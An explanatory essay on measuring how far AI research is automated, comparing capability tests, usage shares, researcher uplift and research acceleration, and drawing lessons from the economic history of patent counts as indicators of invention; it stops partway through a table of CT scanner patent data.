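# Choosing valid indicators for tracking the automation of AI research

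## What is being tracked, and what makes an indicator of it valid

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems: inventing training methods, collecting data, writing and debugging code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable models now give a growing share of it to those models. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing parts of this work that people used to do.

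Governments and forecasters want to know how far the automation of AI research has gone, because AI systems that help to build better AI systems could leave everyone else less time to adapt. The work happens inside a handful of companies, and even insiders with full access can't directly measure how much of it machines do. Observers therefore rely on indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for automation, such as lines of code, published papers, and the length of task a model can finish. An indicator is valid to the degree that changes in it reflect changes in the thing it stands for. Economists who used patents to measure invention struggled with the same difficulty for decades.

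"Automation" has two meanings in this literature. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not anything goes faster. A coding assistant that researchers use all day without finishing any sooner would count only under the second definition. This broader definition suits measurement better because it leaves open whether AI speeds up research. The boundaries of AI R&D also vary. *When AI Builds AI* includes the design and manufacture of better chips, while *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) excludes chip design, so two estimates of the share of AI R&D that is automated may have different denominators.

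### The stages of AI research

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. Apart from communication and reading other people's work, which occur in any science, their tasks consisted of choosing ideas, building experiments, running them and analysing the results.

Researchers spend little of their week choosing ideas, but those choices largely determine how useful the rest of their work is. Automating this task would mean that an AI system proposes ideas, ranks them, and is right often enough for a company to commit chips and staff based on its ranking. There is some evidence of progress. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a test on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and suggested a next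 step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It favored the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in 64%. The increase is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that the model chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement.

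Building covers writing the code for an experiment, debugging it and putting together the dataset. Once this stage is automated, a researcher can describe an experiment in ordinary language and get back a version that runs. In 2024, the two most optimistic of Owen's eight interviewees expected this to happen within five years. It took about two years. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude matched or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment.

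Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run requires spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure and stepping in when something breaks. If this were automated, an AI agent would monitor the run and respond to failures. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to a single obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken an engineer two to three days.

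Analysing results means deciding whether an experiment confirmed the hypothesis, and if not, why. Owen's interviewees considered this and high-level planning among the hardest tasks to automate, because it requires careful reasoning about new situations. AI systems already make charts and find patterns across runs. Under full automation, they would also reach the conclusions, and people would check them.

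The stages differ greatly in how many hours they take, and those hours are a poor guide to a stage's importance. Some interviewees' descriptions of their work suggested that coding agents might take over half of it, but one of them warned that the effect on research could be much larger or smaller than the hours imply.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about AI R&D automation usually concern one of four things. Anthropic's figures from 2026 show how much the four can differ within a single company.

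- What AI can do in a test. Anthropic gives each new model a small training program and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview averaged a speed-up of about 52 times in April; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.
- How much people use it. In May Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a broader company figure: the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision went from 1% in March to 26% in August.
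- Researcher uplift, or how many times faster researchers would have to work, without AI, to produce what they now produce with it. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic itself thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
- R&D acceleration, or how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a chosen earlier period, whatever the cause. In November the news agency AP (2026) reported an independent analysis that had Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before.

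The figures of 52 times, 80%, four times and twice all describe Anthropic in the same year and don't contradict one another, but it is a mistake to quote one as evidence for another. Ability and use can differ. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a company might keep employing people in R&D that AI could do at the same cost, because new tools spread slowly or because regulation requires it. Use and uplift can also differ. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe an earlier trial in which experienced programmers took 20% longer on their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025. A year later, many programmers declined to join the follow-up because they did not want to work without AI. Their refusal made the follow-up an unreliable measure of uplift,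 but it is informative about use.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, separates three versions of uplift that people often confuse. Serial uplift of four means that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, meetings included, four times as fast. Parallel uplift of four means that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people get in each other's way. The third version is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which overstates the benefit if that work included things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Researcher uplift, as defined above, is serial. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was about 1.55, far below the survey's four. For similar reasons, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked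 separately about the speed and the value of people's work in a staff survey.

An uplift figure also depends on its baseline. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people working with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours. The resulting uplift of 1.8 is for one model over another on one task, so it isn't comparable to the survey's figure of four, which compares AI with no AI.

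An invented laboratory shows how any two of the four quantities can move apart. Its staff stays the same size for five quarters.

| Quarter | What happens | Test tasks passed | Code written by AI | Researcher uplift | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 40% | 30% | 1.2× | 1.0 |
| 2 | A stronger model exists, but staff may not use it yet | 70% | 30% | 1.2× | 1.0 |
| 3 | Staff hand it most of their coding, and checking its work eats up the time saved | 70% | 80% | 1.2× | 1.0 |
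| 4 | Better review tools clear the checking; the company moves half its experiment chips to paying customers | 70% | 80% | 2.0× | 1.0 |
| 5 | The chips come back | 70% | 80% | 2.0× | 1.3 |

In each quarter after the first, one of the four changes and the other three stay the same, so no two have to move together. Someone tracking only the test would report a large improvement in the second quarter, although the laboratory's work had not changed. Someone tracking only the pace would see no change until the fifth quarter, and might then attribute the increase to the chips. That would correctly explain the increase since the fourth quarter, but not the increase since the first, when the laboratory had the same chips and progressed more slowly.

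### Output and propensity

Most indicators are counts, and a count depends on two things at once:

indicator = research output × propensity

Propensity is the number of countable items, such as patents, papers or lines of code, per unit of real research output. A laboratory that splits the same research into twice as many papers doubles its propensity without changing its research output. The economist Zvi Griliches similarly modelled patents as a noisy multiple of new knowledge.

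Growth in the indicator is therefore growth in output plus growth in propensity. If a count rises by 50% while propensity rises by 40%, output has grown by a factor of 1.5 / 1.4 = 1.07, or about 7%. Subtracting the percentages gives 10%, which is too high because percentage changes add up only approximately, and only when they are small. Logarithms add exactly, so subtracting them gives 0.405 − 0.336 = 0.069, which again corresponds to about 7%. An observer who saw only the count and assumed that propensity was stable would report 50% growth in output, about seven times the true figure.

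A low propensity is not a problem in itself. If a laboratory published one paper for every hundred discoveries every year, its papers would still track its discoveries. Propensity distorts a trend only if it changes over time, and a comparison between companies only if it differs between them. In AI research, the tools that may be raising output also make code and text easier to produce, so propensity is liable to shift at the same time as output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher's note on uplift at Anthropic, gives a rough idea of the size of this shift. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI.

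The identity fits test scores less neatly, but the points a model gains per unit of real research ability are a counterpart to propensity. This ratio rises when a developer trains a model on problems that resemble the test.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Uplift and acceleration differ mainly because research needs more than researchers. Someone has to test each idea, and the test takes computing power, known as experiment compute to set it apart from the power that goes into the final training run. A production function is a formula that turns such inputs into output. The simplest one for AI research comes from Greenblatt's Redwood Research post:

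progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Both inputs start at 1. Labour counts researchers at their effective speed, so an uplift of two doubles labour. The exponents are elasticities, which means that with compute fixed, 1% more labour gives about 0.55% faster progress. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress.

Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The researchers have ideas and code ready twice as fast, but they have to test them on the same chips. Doubling the pace through labour alone takes 2^(1/0.55), or roughly 3.5, times as much labour. The same arithmetic explains the invented laboratory's fourth quarter. Uplift rose from 1.2 to 2.0, which multiplied the pace by 1.32, and halving the chips multiplied it by 0.73. The product is 0.97, so the pace barely changed.

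These exponents are one person's judgement, and the answer is sensitive to them. Greenblatt also finds it somewhat plausible that the exponents are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Doubling the pace would take 2.7 times the labour in the first case and ten times in the second. The shape of the formula is also an assumption. It fixes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at one, so enough extra labour can always make up for scarce compute. If research instead needs the two in roughly fixed proportions, extra labour soon adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour if AI can help with only some parts of research. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

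The formula also covers only progress in algorithms. AI improves partly because companies pay for larger training runs, and Greenblatt attributes about a third of overall progress to these. Faster researchers don't directly speed up that third, so doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 5.3. Other estimates are higher. According to Greenblatt, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight. Anthropic has said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be about forty if that uplift is the survey's figure of four. Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate. An outsider who knew the uplift exactly would therefore still face a wide dispute over what it meant for the pace of AI.

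On this formula, growth in compute alone could raise the pace of algorithmic progress by about 60% in a year when AI gave researchers no additional help. Kwa puts the growth of compute at threefold a year, and 3^0.45 is about 1.6.

### Five questions for any indicator

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, arguing that none correlates perfectly with automation and that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Judging an indicator's weaknesses means answering five questions.

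1. How much of the work does it cover? Counts of merged code bear on building experiments and hardly at all on choosing ideas or analysing results. Many benchmarks have the same slant towards software engineering.

2. Is propensity stable? Anything other than research that changes the number of units belongs here: wordier code, a new publishing habit, a different rule for what counts as a contribution.

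3. Are the units of equal value? Wordier code is more lines for the same function. A separate problem is code that does something new but hardly worth doing. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who redo a project's entire statistical analysis for the sake of one sanity check. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 which, by the supervising engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. It also lists them among work that would not have happened otherwise, so booking them as four years of research output would be generous.

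4. Can anyone attribute the change to AI? Hiring and extra compute also speed research up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the company's recent acceleration and gets less than half once growth in R&D compute enters the sum.

5. Who reports it, and with what incentive? Toner and colleagues found that outside evidence on automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The incentives don't all point the same way. A company that sells coding tools gains from impressive figures, but Anthropic also treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold in its risk assessments, which is a reason to prefer modest ones. Then there is secrecy towards competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave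 the evaluators a high level of access and then redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

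## Patent counts and the changing propensity to patent

Economists have more experience with changing propensity in patent counts than in any other indicator. At least three times in the twentieth century, US patent counts rose or fell in a way that suggested a change in the rate of invention, and economists had to work out whether that rate had really changed or only the share of inventions being patented. They have largely settled one of these cases, and the other two are still partly open.

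### What a patent records

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or using a specific new device, substance or process for a set number of years, in exchange for publishing a description of it. A government examiner first checks that the invention is new and potentially useful. The standard is fairly low. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, likens it to the standard for an article in a scientific journal. In the 1970s, examiners granted about 65% of applications in the US, more than 90% in France and about 35% in Germany.

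An invention is therefore counted only if the inventor thinks protection is worth the fees, the time and the loss of secrecy, and the examiner agrees to grant a patent. Either standard can become stricter or looser while the rate of invention stays the same.

Economists counted patents anyway because they had little other data. General statistics on R&D spending did not exist before the late 1950s, whereas patent records went back to the nineteenth century and gave a date, an inventor and a technical class for every entry. Jacob Schmookler, who pioneered this work in the early 1950s, hoped that patents would measure the output of invention and so explain why the US economy got more out of the same labour and capital over time. But the number of patents had little relation to productivity growth, so Schmookler reinterpreted patents as a measure of inventive activity, meaning the hours people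 put into devising new products and processes. In this reading, patents measure an input to technical progress, which is less than he had hoped for but still valuable when no other record of that input exists.

Even sorting patents into categories can produce false trends. The US Patent Office classifies inventions by how they work, so one subclass contained both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. When US statisticians assigned these classes to industries, Japan's aircraft patenting appeared to be growing fast, although Japan hardly had an aircraft industry. The statisticians had counted engine patents under both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese ones were for cars.

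### Knowledge plus error

Griliches set out the logic of patent counting in three equations:

K = R + u

P = aK + v

Z = bK + e

K is the economically valuable knowledge a firm adds in a given period, which nobody can observe. R is what the firm spends on research, and u is luck and anything else that makes research more or less fruitful. P is the number of patents. The coefficient a is the propensity to patent, and v is the error in the relationship between K and P. Z is a later benefit of the knowledge, such as profits or a higher share price, and e is the error in Z. The model assumes that u, v and e are independent.

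We can't observe K, so we can't directly check how closely patents follow it. Substituting R + u for K gives P = aR + au + v. Luck in research (u) and error in patenting (v) both weaken the correlation between patents and research spending, but only v weakens the correlation between patents and knowledge. The first correlation, which can be calculated from data, is therefore a lower bound on the second.

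In the studies that Griliches reviewed, R&D spending typically accounted for about 90% of the variation in patents between firms, but only about 30% of the variation within a single firm over time. The low figure could mean that patents are a poor guide to short-run changes in knowledge, or that they are a good guide and research results vary unpredictably from year to year. The economist Ariel Pakes used stock-market returns to distinguish these explanations, reasoning that a real advance should raise a company's value but a random change in patenting should not. Pakes estimated that noise made up about 25% of the differences in patenting between firms and about 95% of the fluctuations within a firm.

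The 90% figure is also limited because the model treats a as a constant. If every firm began to file twice as many patents for the same knowledge, patent counts would double, but the correlation across firms would not change. Even a strong correlation in a given year therefore can't show whether a trend in the count reflects a change in knowledge.

Pakes and Griliches (1984), in *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level*, ran into this problem with 121 US firms between 1968 and 1975. They worked in logarithms and allowed both research productivity and the propensity to patent to drift over time. Without the time lags and the adjustments for individual firms, their model is:

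k = bt + θr + u

p = dt + βk + v

Here t is the year, b is the drift in research productivity, d is the drift in propensity, and θ and β are elasticities. Substituting for k gives p = (d + βb)t + βθr + βu + v. We can estimate only the sum d + βb from the data on patents and R&D. If β is one and patents fall by 2% a year relative to what R&D spending predicts, a 2% annual decline in propensity and a 2% annual decline in research productivity would fit the data equally well. The trend was negative in every industry except drugs, where the Patent Office had relaxed its rules on natural substances. Pakes and Griliches said they could not choose between the two explanations without another indicator of knowledge.

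Comparisons between firms can also mislead because the R&D figure may be wrong. *Who Does R&D and Who Patents?* (Bound, Cummins and colleagues, 1982) assembled data on about 2,600 manufacturing firms and found that small ones produced far more patents per R&D dollar. Griliches thought this came mostly from the sample, not from small firms being more efficient. The sample included about two-thirds of all large manufacturers but only about 1% of small ones, which were those successful enough to have publicly traded shares. Small firms also do much of their inventing outside any formal R&D budget, so their recorded R&D is too low and their ratio of patents to R&D is too high.

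### The fall in US grants during the 1970s

The number of patents granted in the US peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the following decade. Productivity growth slowed around the same time, and many people took the fall in patents to mean that the world was running out of things to invent, or that the US was losing its lead in invention.

Griliches compared grants with applications. Inventors decide how many applications to file, whereas the number of grants in a year also depends on how fast the Patent Office works. He calculated how many patents the office would have granted if it had always approved 65% of applications and always taken equally long to do so:

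predicted grants = 0.65 × (0.10 A₁ + 0.61 A₂ + 0.25 A₃ + 0.04 A₄)

A₁ is the number of applications one year earlier, A₂ the number two years earlier, and so on. Predicted grants were nearly flat through the 1970s. Actual grants followed the number of examiners, and were roughly 10% higher when there were 10% more examiners. In 1979, the year of the sharpest dip, the patent office had no money to print the patents it had already approved. Griliches called the apparent technological decline a "bureaucratic mirage".

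The comparison is convincing because a shortage of examiners or of money to print patents can't directly reduce the number of applications inventors file. It could reduce them indirectly, since long delays make a patent less valuable, and Schmookler blamed delays for some of the weakness in patenting after the Second World War. But total applications barely fell in the 1970s, so any such effect must have been small or offset by something else.

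The mirage doesn't explain everything, however. Applications by US residents fell by about 11% between 1968–71 and 1977–83, but the total didn't show this because foreign applications were growing. Griliches suggested that the oil shocks and governments' anti-inflation policies had made invention less attractive, but he didn't claim to have explained the whole decline.

### Fewer patents per research dollar

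Over a longer period, the puzzle is that patents did not grow along with research. Applications by US residents peaked in the late 1920s and were roughly flat for decades after the Second World War. Between 1954 and 1987, companies' real spending on R&D grew by about 5% a year, so patents per R&D dollar fell at about the same rate. As early as 1935, the sociologist Robert Merton noticed that US patents had barely kept up with population since 1885 and suspected that technical progress was slowing.

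One possible explanation for the fall in patents per dollar of R&D is that research has diminishing returns. Economists who followed individual firms over time found that patents rose less than proportionally with R&D, with an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.6, so doubling a firm's R&D would yield only 23% to 52% more patents. Griliches found a similar pattern in the national figures, with an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4. If R&D grows by 5% a year, patents should then grow by 1% to 2% a year. They did not grow at all, which leaves an unexplained shortfall of 1% to 2% a year. If these elasticities are right, diminishing returns explain most of the fall in patents per dollar.

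Griliches doubted regressions suggesting that a firm's patents rise more slowly than its R&D spending. Most R&D money goes on developing existing projects, which produces few patents. A firm's budget can jump because a product is nearly ready for the market, while the part of its work that leads to patents hasn't changed. In a regression, this looks like research failing to produce patents. He showed how little could be concluded from the data by running the regression in reverse, estimating how R&D changes with patents. The elasticity was 0.1 to 0.2, which implies that patents rise five to ten times as fast as R&D. He didn't believe this result either. Across different firms, at least above a minimum size, patents rose roughly in proportion to R&D.

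The other possible explanation is that firms stopped patenting minor inventions because rising wages increased the cost of the hours that inventors and lawyers spend on an application. Fewer patents could then represent just as much new knowledge. Evidence from Europe, where owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force, supports this explanation. Patents per scientist fell sharply between 1965 and 1975, but their estimated total value per scientist hardly changed in Germany and the UK and fell only slightly in France.

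Several more specific versions of this reading have held up less well. Schmookler thought that research had moved towards industries that rely on secrecy rather than patents. Griliches tested this by holding each industry's ratio of patents to R&D fixed and varying only the mix of industries between 1957 and 1985. The shift explained a drop of about 3%, far too little to account for the decline. He also considered whether the official price indices understated the rising cost of research. An error of 3 to 4 percentage points a year would remove most of the decline. But the extra rise in cost would itself need explaining, and one possible explanation is that the easy discoveries had run out, which is the diminishing-returns reading again.

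A 1986 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that patent counts changed in meaning. According to Griliches, Mansfield found that major US corporations had not reduced the fraction of their inventions that they patented. If so, fewer patents per dollar would mean fewer inventions per dollar, at least at those companies. They weren't necessarily producing less value, because their inventions could have become more important on average. The finding also doesn't cover independent inventors, whose patenting declined significantly.

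In the abstract of his survey, Griliches favours the changed meaning of patents over diminishing returns as an explanation, but in the survey itself he concludes that the data can't settle the question. The evidence supports the more cautious conclusion. Productivity statistics are little help, because patented inventions account for at most a quarter of productivity growth by his estimate. Even if a third of the 10% fall in patent applications had reflected a real fall in innovation, detecting it would have taken more than seven years of productivity data.

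### The surge of the 1980s

Hall (2004), in *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, dates the reversal of this trend to 1984, when growth in successful US patent applications jumped from an average of 0.3% a year to about 7%. R&D also grew, but much more slowly.

One obvious possible explanation for the rise in patenting was the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which Congress created in 1982 to hear all patent appeals. Jaffe (1999), in *The U.S. Patent System in Transition*, reports that it ruled for patent owners more often than earlier appeal courts had. Before 1980, appeal courts upheld 62% of lower-court decisions that found a patent valid and infringed. Between 1982 and 1990, they upheld 90%. A patent that is easier to enforce is worth more, so inventors might have started patenting things they would previously have kept to themselves.

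Kortum and Lerner (1998), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this "friendly court" explanation against three others. Large companies might have changed the patent system in their favour ("regulatory capture"), a few new fields such as biotechnology might have opened up ("fertile technology"), or research in general might have become more productive.

Their test of the friendly-court explanation used the fact that inventors can seek patents in more than one country. A friendlier US court makes US patents more valuable to all inventors, including German and Japanese ones, but doesn't make German patents more valuable to Americans. If American research became more inventive instead, Americans would have more to patent both at home and abroad, while foreigners would have no new reason to file in the US.

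| Filings | If US patents became more valuable | If Americans had more to patent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Americans in the US | Faster growth | Faster growth | Faster growth |
| By foreigners in the US | Faster growth | No change | Growth continued without speeding up |
| By Americans abroad | No change | Faster growth | Growth |

The first row alone cannot distinguish between the explanations, but the other two favour more invention over a friendlier court. Kortum and Lerner rejected the regulatory capture explanation because new and small patent owners had increased their share of patents. They rejected the fertile technology explanation because patenting had sped up in about 70% of all patent classes. The remaining explanation was more productive research, which they attributed to better management.

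This conclusion has two problems. First, Jaffe points out that the timing is wrong, because R&D spending began to rise in the second half of the 1970s and patents about a decade later, although other studies find almost no lag between a firm's R&D and its patent applications. Second, the explanation itself involves a change in the propensity to patent. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 1998 summary of the paper, part of the improvement in management was a shift towards applied research, which leads to more patentable discoveries. A company that moves its scientists from basic questions to patentable products will get more patents without necessarily producing more knowledge. The test may therefore have ruled out the court as the cause without ruling out every other change in propensity.

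### Semiconductor firms and their unused inventions

*The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) studied the semiconductor industry, where the surge was especially strong. US semiconductor firms obtained about 0.3 patents per million dollars of real R&D in 1982 and about 0.6 in 1992. Meanwhile, the ratio hardly changed in manufacturing as a whole and fell in pharmaceuticals. Yet research managers in semiconductors consistently said in surveys that patents were among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. Chips become obsolete quickly, and being first to market matters more than patent protection.

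Researchers who interviewed people at seven firms learned that some large manufacturers had begun to "harvest" inventions they already had. One company raised its patent filings from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996 while its R&D budget stayed fairly stable. An interviewee said there were "a lot of patentable inventions sitting around" that the firm had never spent the money to patent.

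Firms patented more because they feared other people's patents. In 1986 the courts forced Kodak out of the instant-camera business for infringing Polaroid's patents, and the damages eventually came to almost a billion dollars. A modern chip contains hundreds or thousands of technologies that someone else might own, and stopping a chip factory for a week could cost millions. A company with many patents could threaten to sue in return and negotiate a licence on better terms. Some licensing negotiations even valued each side's portfolio by the number of patents in it, which gave firms a reason to patent trivial inventions. Jaffe notes that in such a race every firm can gain from having more patents while the industry as a whole gains nothing, which would explain why managers continued to rate patents poorly.

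Statistics on 95 firms between 1979 and 1995 fit this account. Among the 34 that were publicly traded throughout, a firm with 10% more R&D per employee than another of the same size could expect about 4.5% more patents in 1979–83. By 1989–93 the difference was about 0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. The value of a firm's plant and equipment per employee had no clear effect in the early period, but in the later one, 10% more of it was associated with about 5.6% more patents. Patents in this group therefore lost much of their validity as an indicator of research while their number was rising rapidly.

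Some of the growth was not defensive, since companies that design chips and pay others to manufacture them also patented heavily after 1982, and they told Hall and Ziedonis that they needed patents to attract investors and protect their products. Hall and Ziedonis also conducted only seven interviews, and their statistics leave out large diversified companies such as IBM. But the evidence of harvesting is hard to dismiss, because it comes from people who saw filings rise without a matching change in research.

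Hall and Ziedonis argue that Kortum and Lerner dismissed the legal changes too quickly because they relied on national totals. Kortum and Lerner's international test depends on the assumption that a friendlier court would increase foreign filings generally. If the court mainly frightened companies with expensive factories in a few industries, the effect could be hard to detect among all the other foreign applicants. A company that has set up a department to find inventions to patent could well use it to file abroad too, and filings by Americans abroad would then rise for reasons other than better research.

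Hall also found a weakness in the argument that patent growth across most technologies must reflect better research. When Hall sorted patents by the industry of the company that owned them, the increase occurred only among firms in electrical equipment, computing and instruments, which had begun patenting more in every technology. That looks more like a change of strategy in one part of the economy than a general improvement in research. Cook (2007), in *On Understanding the Increase in U.S. Patent Litigation*, studied lawsuits and concluded that friendlier courts and more productive research had both contributed to their growth. Both probably contributed to the patent surge as a whole too, but nobody has established the proportions.

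### Asking firms about their patents

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 R&D laboratories in US manufacturing what they patented and why. In most industries, firms relied less on patents than on any other way of protecting their inventions, including secrecy and getting to market first. A patent count therefore misses much of what these laboratories produced.

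Reasons for patenting also varied by industry. In industries such as chemicals, where a product typically depends on only a few patents, firms often used them to stop rivals from developing substitutes. Cohen and colleagues found that firms in telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, where a product can involve a great many patents, were much more likely to use them to force rivals to negotiate. The same number of patents can therefore reflect very different amounts of research in chemicals and in semiconductors.

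Patents per R&D dollar can be a poor measure of the propensity to patent, though many economists have used it in place of a survey. In an earlier survey, drug companies gave patents the highest rating of any industry for protecting inventions, yet they obtained far fewer patents per R&D dollar than paper companies, which rated patents below average. Griliches's explanation is that good protection encourages drug companies to spend more on research as well as to patent more, so the ratio needn't rise.

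The 1994 survey covers a single year, so on its own it can't show whether the propensity to patent was changing. Comparing it with the 1983 survey shows that managers did not come to regard patents as more effective during the surge. But they may have been considering how well patents protect individual inventions, not the bargaining value of a large collection. Tracking propensity directly would require repeatedly asking firms what fraction of their inventions they patent.

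### Whether to use patent counts at all

Schmookler defended the cautious use of patent statistics by arguing that, without them, economists would learn nothing about matters on which no other data exist.

*On the Abuse of Patents as Economic Indicators* (1998), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*, rejects this defence. It argues that many valuable advances can't be patented, and that firms don't patent most of those that can. The practical know-how that often stops competitors from copying a product is hard to write down in an application. Patents vary enormously in value, some are filed only defensively, and the legal requirements differ between countries and change over time. The article concludes that no correction can turn such data into a reliable measure of invention. It also criticises researchers for listing these problems at the start of a paper and then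 ignoring them.

The complaint about researchers' habits is fair, but the conclusion that no correction can work is too strong. A low propensity to patent doesn't distort a trend as long as it is steady, so a list of things that patents leave out doesn't show that the trend is wrong. Someone did identify and remove a specific distortion in the 1970s fall in grants. Still, a critic could reasonably say that decades of careful work haven't resolved the dispute over patents per R&D dollar. Griliches concluded that we should trust patents to show large differences between firms, especially where R&D figures are missing, but be wary of reading much into even sizeable changes over time.

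### Finding a second series

In the more successful arguments in this literature, researchers suspected a particular change in propensity and then checked numbers that the change could not have affected. Griliches looked at patent applications because he suspected that the Patent Office was the source of the change. Kortum and Lerner suspected the US courts, so they looked at patents that Americans sought in other countries.

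When the second series moves in proportion to real output, an observer can also use it to measure the distortion. In the earlier example, where the count rose by 50%, the observer had to know that propensity had risen by 40%, which normally nobody knows. But if a series unaffected by the change in propensity rose by 7%, dividing 1.50 by 1.07 gives about 1.40, which is the 40% rise in propensity.

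The second series has to meet three conditions, and the patent cases show how each can fail. First, the suspected change must not affect it, which is doubtful for foreign patents if companies look for patentable inventions for every market at once. Second, it must respond noticeably to real output, a condition that productivity statistics did not meet for Griliches. Third, it must suit the explanation being tested, because it can rule out only that one. Foreign filings could be evidence against the explanation that a friendlier court raised patenting, but not against a shift towards applied research, which would have raised patents both at home and abroad.

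The same approach can be used for AI research. If coding assistants make programs wordier, for instance, counting the lines in a different set of programs won't help, because those programs may be wordier too. A better check is to measure how many hours people need to reach a fixed research result, as METR did when it compared two Claude models, because extra lines of code don't by themselves bring the result closer.

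## Weighting patents by citations and other estimates of value

Even if the propensity to patent never changed, a simple count would give a patent on the first CT scanner the same weight as a patent on a slightly better hinge. Most patents are worth little and a few are worth a great deal, so the count can rise while the total value of the inventions falls. Suppose a company obtains 100 patents in a year, 10 worth $5 million each and 90 worth $10,000 each, for a total of $50.9 million. The next year it obtains 150 patents, 9 worth $5 million each and 141 worth $10,000 each, for a total of $46.4 million. The count has risen by 50%, but the total value has fallen by about 9%.

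In 1990 Griliches wrote that economists rarely knew which patents were the valuable ones and had no good procedure for weighting them. One candidate was citation weighting, which counts a patent more heavily the more often later patents cite it. The citations were already available, because the front page of every US patent lists earlier patents on related inventions. Companies mostly pay for research they expect to profit from, so a patent that attracts citations year after year probably opened up a line of work worth pursuing.

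The link between a patent's citations and its value was still only an argument, but people were already relying on it. In 1988 the American press reported that Japan was overtaking the US in innovation, based on how much more frequently Japanese patents were cited. Trajtenberg (1990) objected in *A Penny for Your Quotes* that this can't prove anything by itself, and that citations first had to be compared with a separate measure of value.

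### The CT scanner study

Trajtenberg made this comparison for computed tomography (CT) scanners. The British firm EMI developed the first one in the early 1970s, and about twenty other firms followed. The technology had largely matured by the end of the decade, so the study could cover almost its whole history.

The value estimates came from earlier work, Trajtenberg (1989), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations*. Trajtenberg had collected the price and features of every scanner marketed in the US up to 1982, with details of the sales to American hospitals. The hospitals' choices showed how much they would pay for a faster machine or a sharper image. From this he calculated what the whole range of scanners on sale in a given year was worth to a typical buyer. In its simplest form, the formula is:

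W = ln(e^φ₁ + e^φ₂ + …) / λ

Each φ is the attractiveness of one scanner, given its features and price, and λ converts the result into dollars. The value of a year's innovation is W for that year's range of scanners minus W for the previous year's. If the market starts with one scanner with a φ of 1 and a better one with a φ of 2 arrives, the logarithm rises from 1 to 2.31. If the new scanner is only as good as the old one, the logarithm rises to 1.69. Even a copy therefore adds value, which is a known weakness of this kind of model. The 1989 paper used a version that groups similar products to reduce this effect. The total value is the gain multiplied by the number of present and future buyers, and calculating it requires no patent data.

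For the patents, Trajtenberg found all 456 that the US had granted for CT by the end of 1986 and counted how often they cited one another. Each patent counted once for itself and once for every citation it received:

weighted count = sum of (1 + citations)

Almost half the patents received no citations. The 12% with five or more received 58% of all citations, and the first patent received 72. Amounts in the table are in 1982 dollars.

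| Year of application | Patents | Weighted count | R&D ($ million) | Value of the year's innovations ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 21 | 199 | 23 | 6,926 |
| 1975 | 48 | 242 | 60 | 1,503 |
| 1976 | 66 | 235 | 96 | 5,959 |
| 1977 | 115 | 260 | 80 | 997 |
| 1978 | 71 | 126 | 64 | 79 |
| 1979 | 59 | 88 | 56 | 73 |

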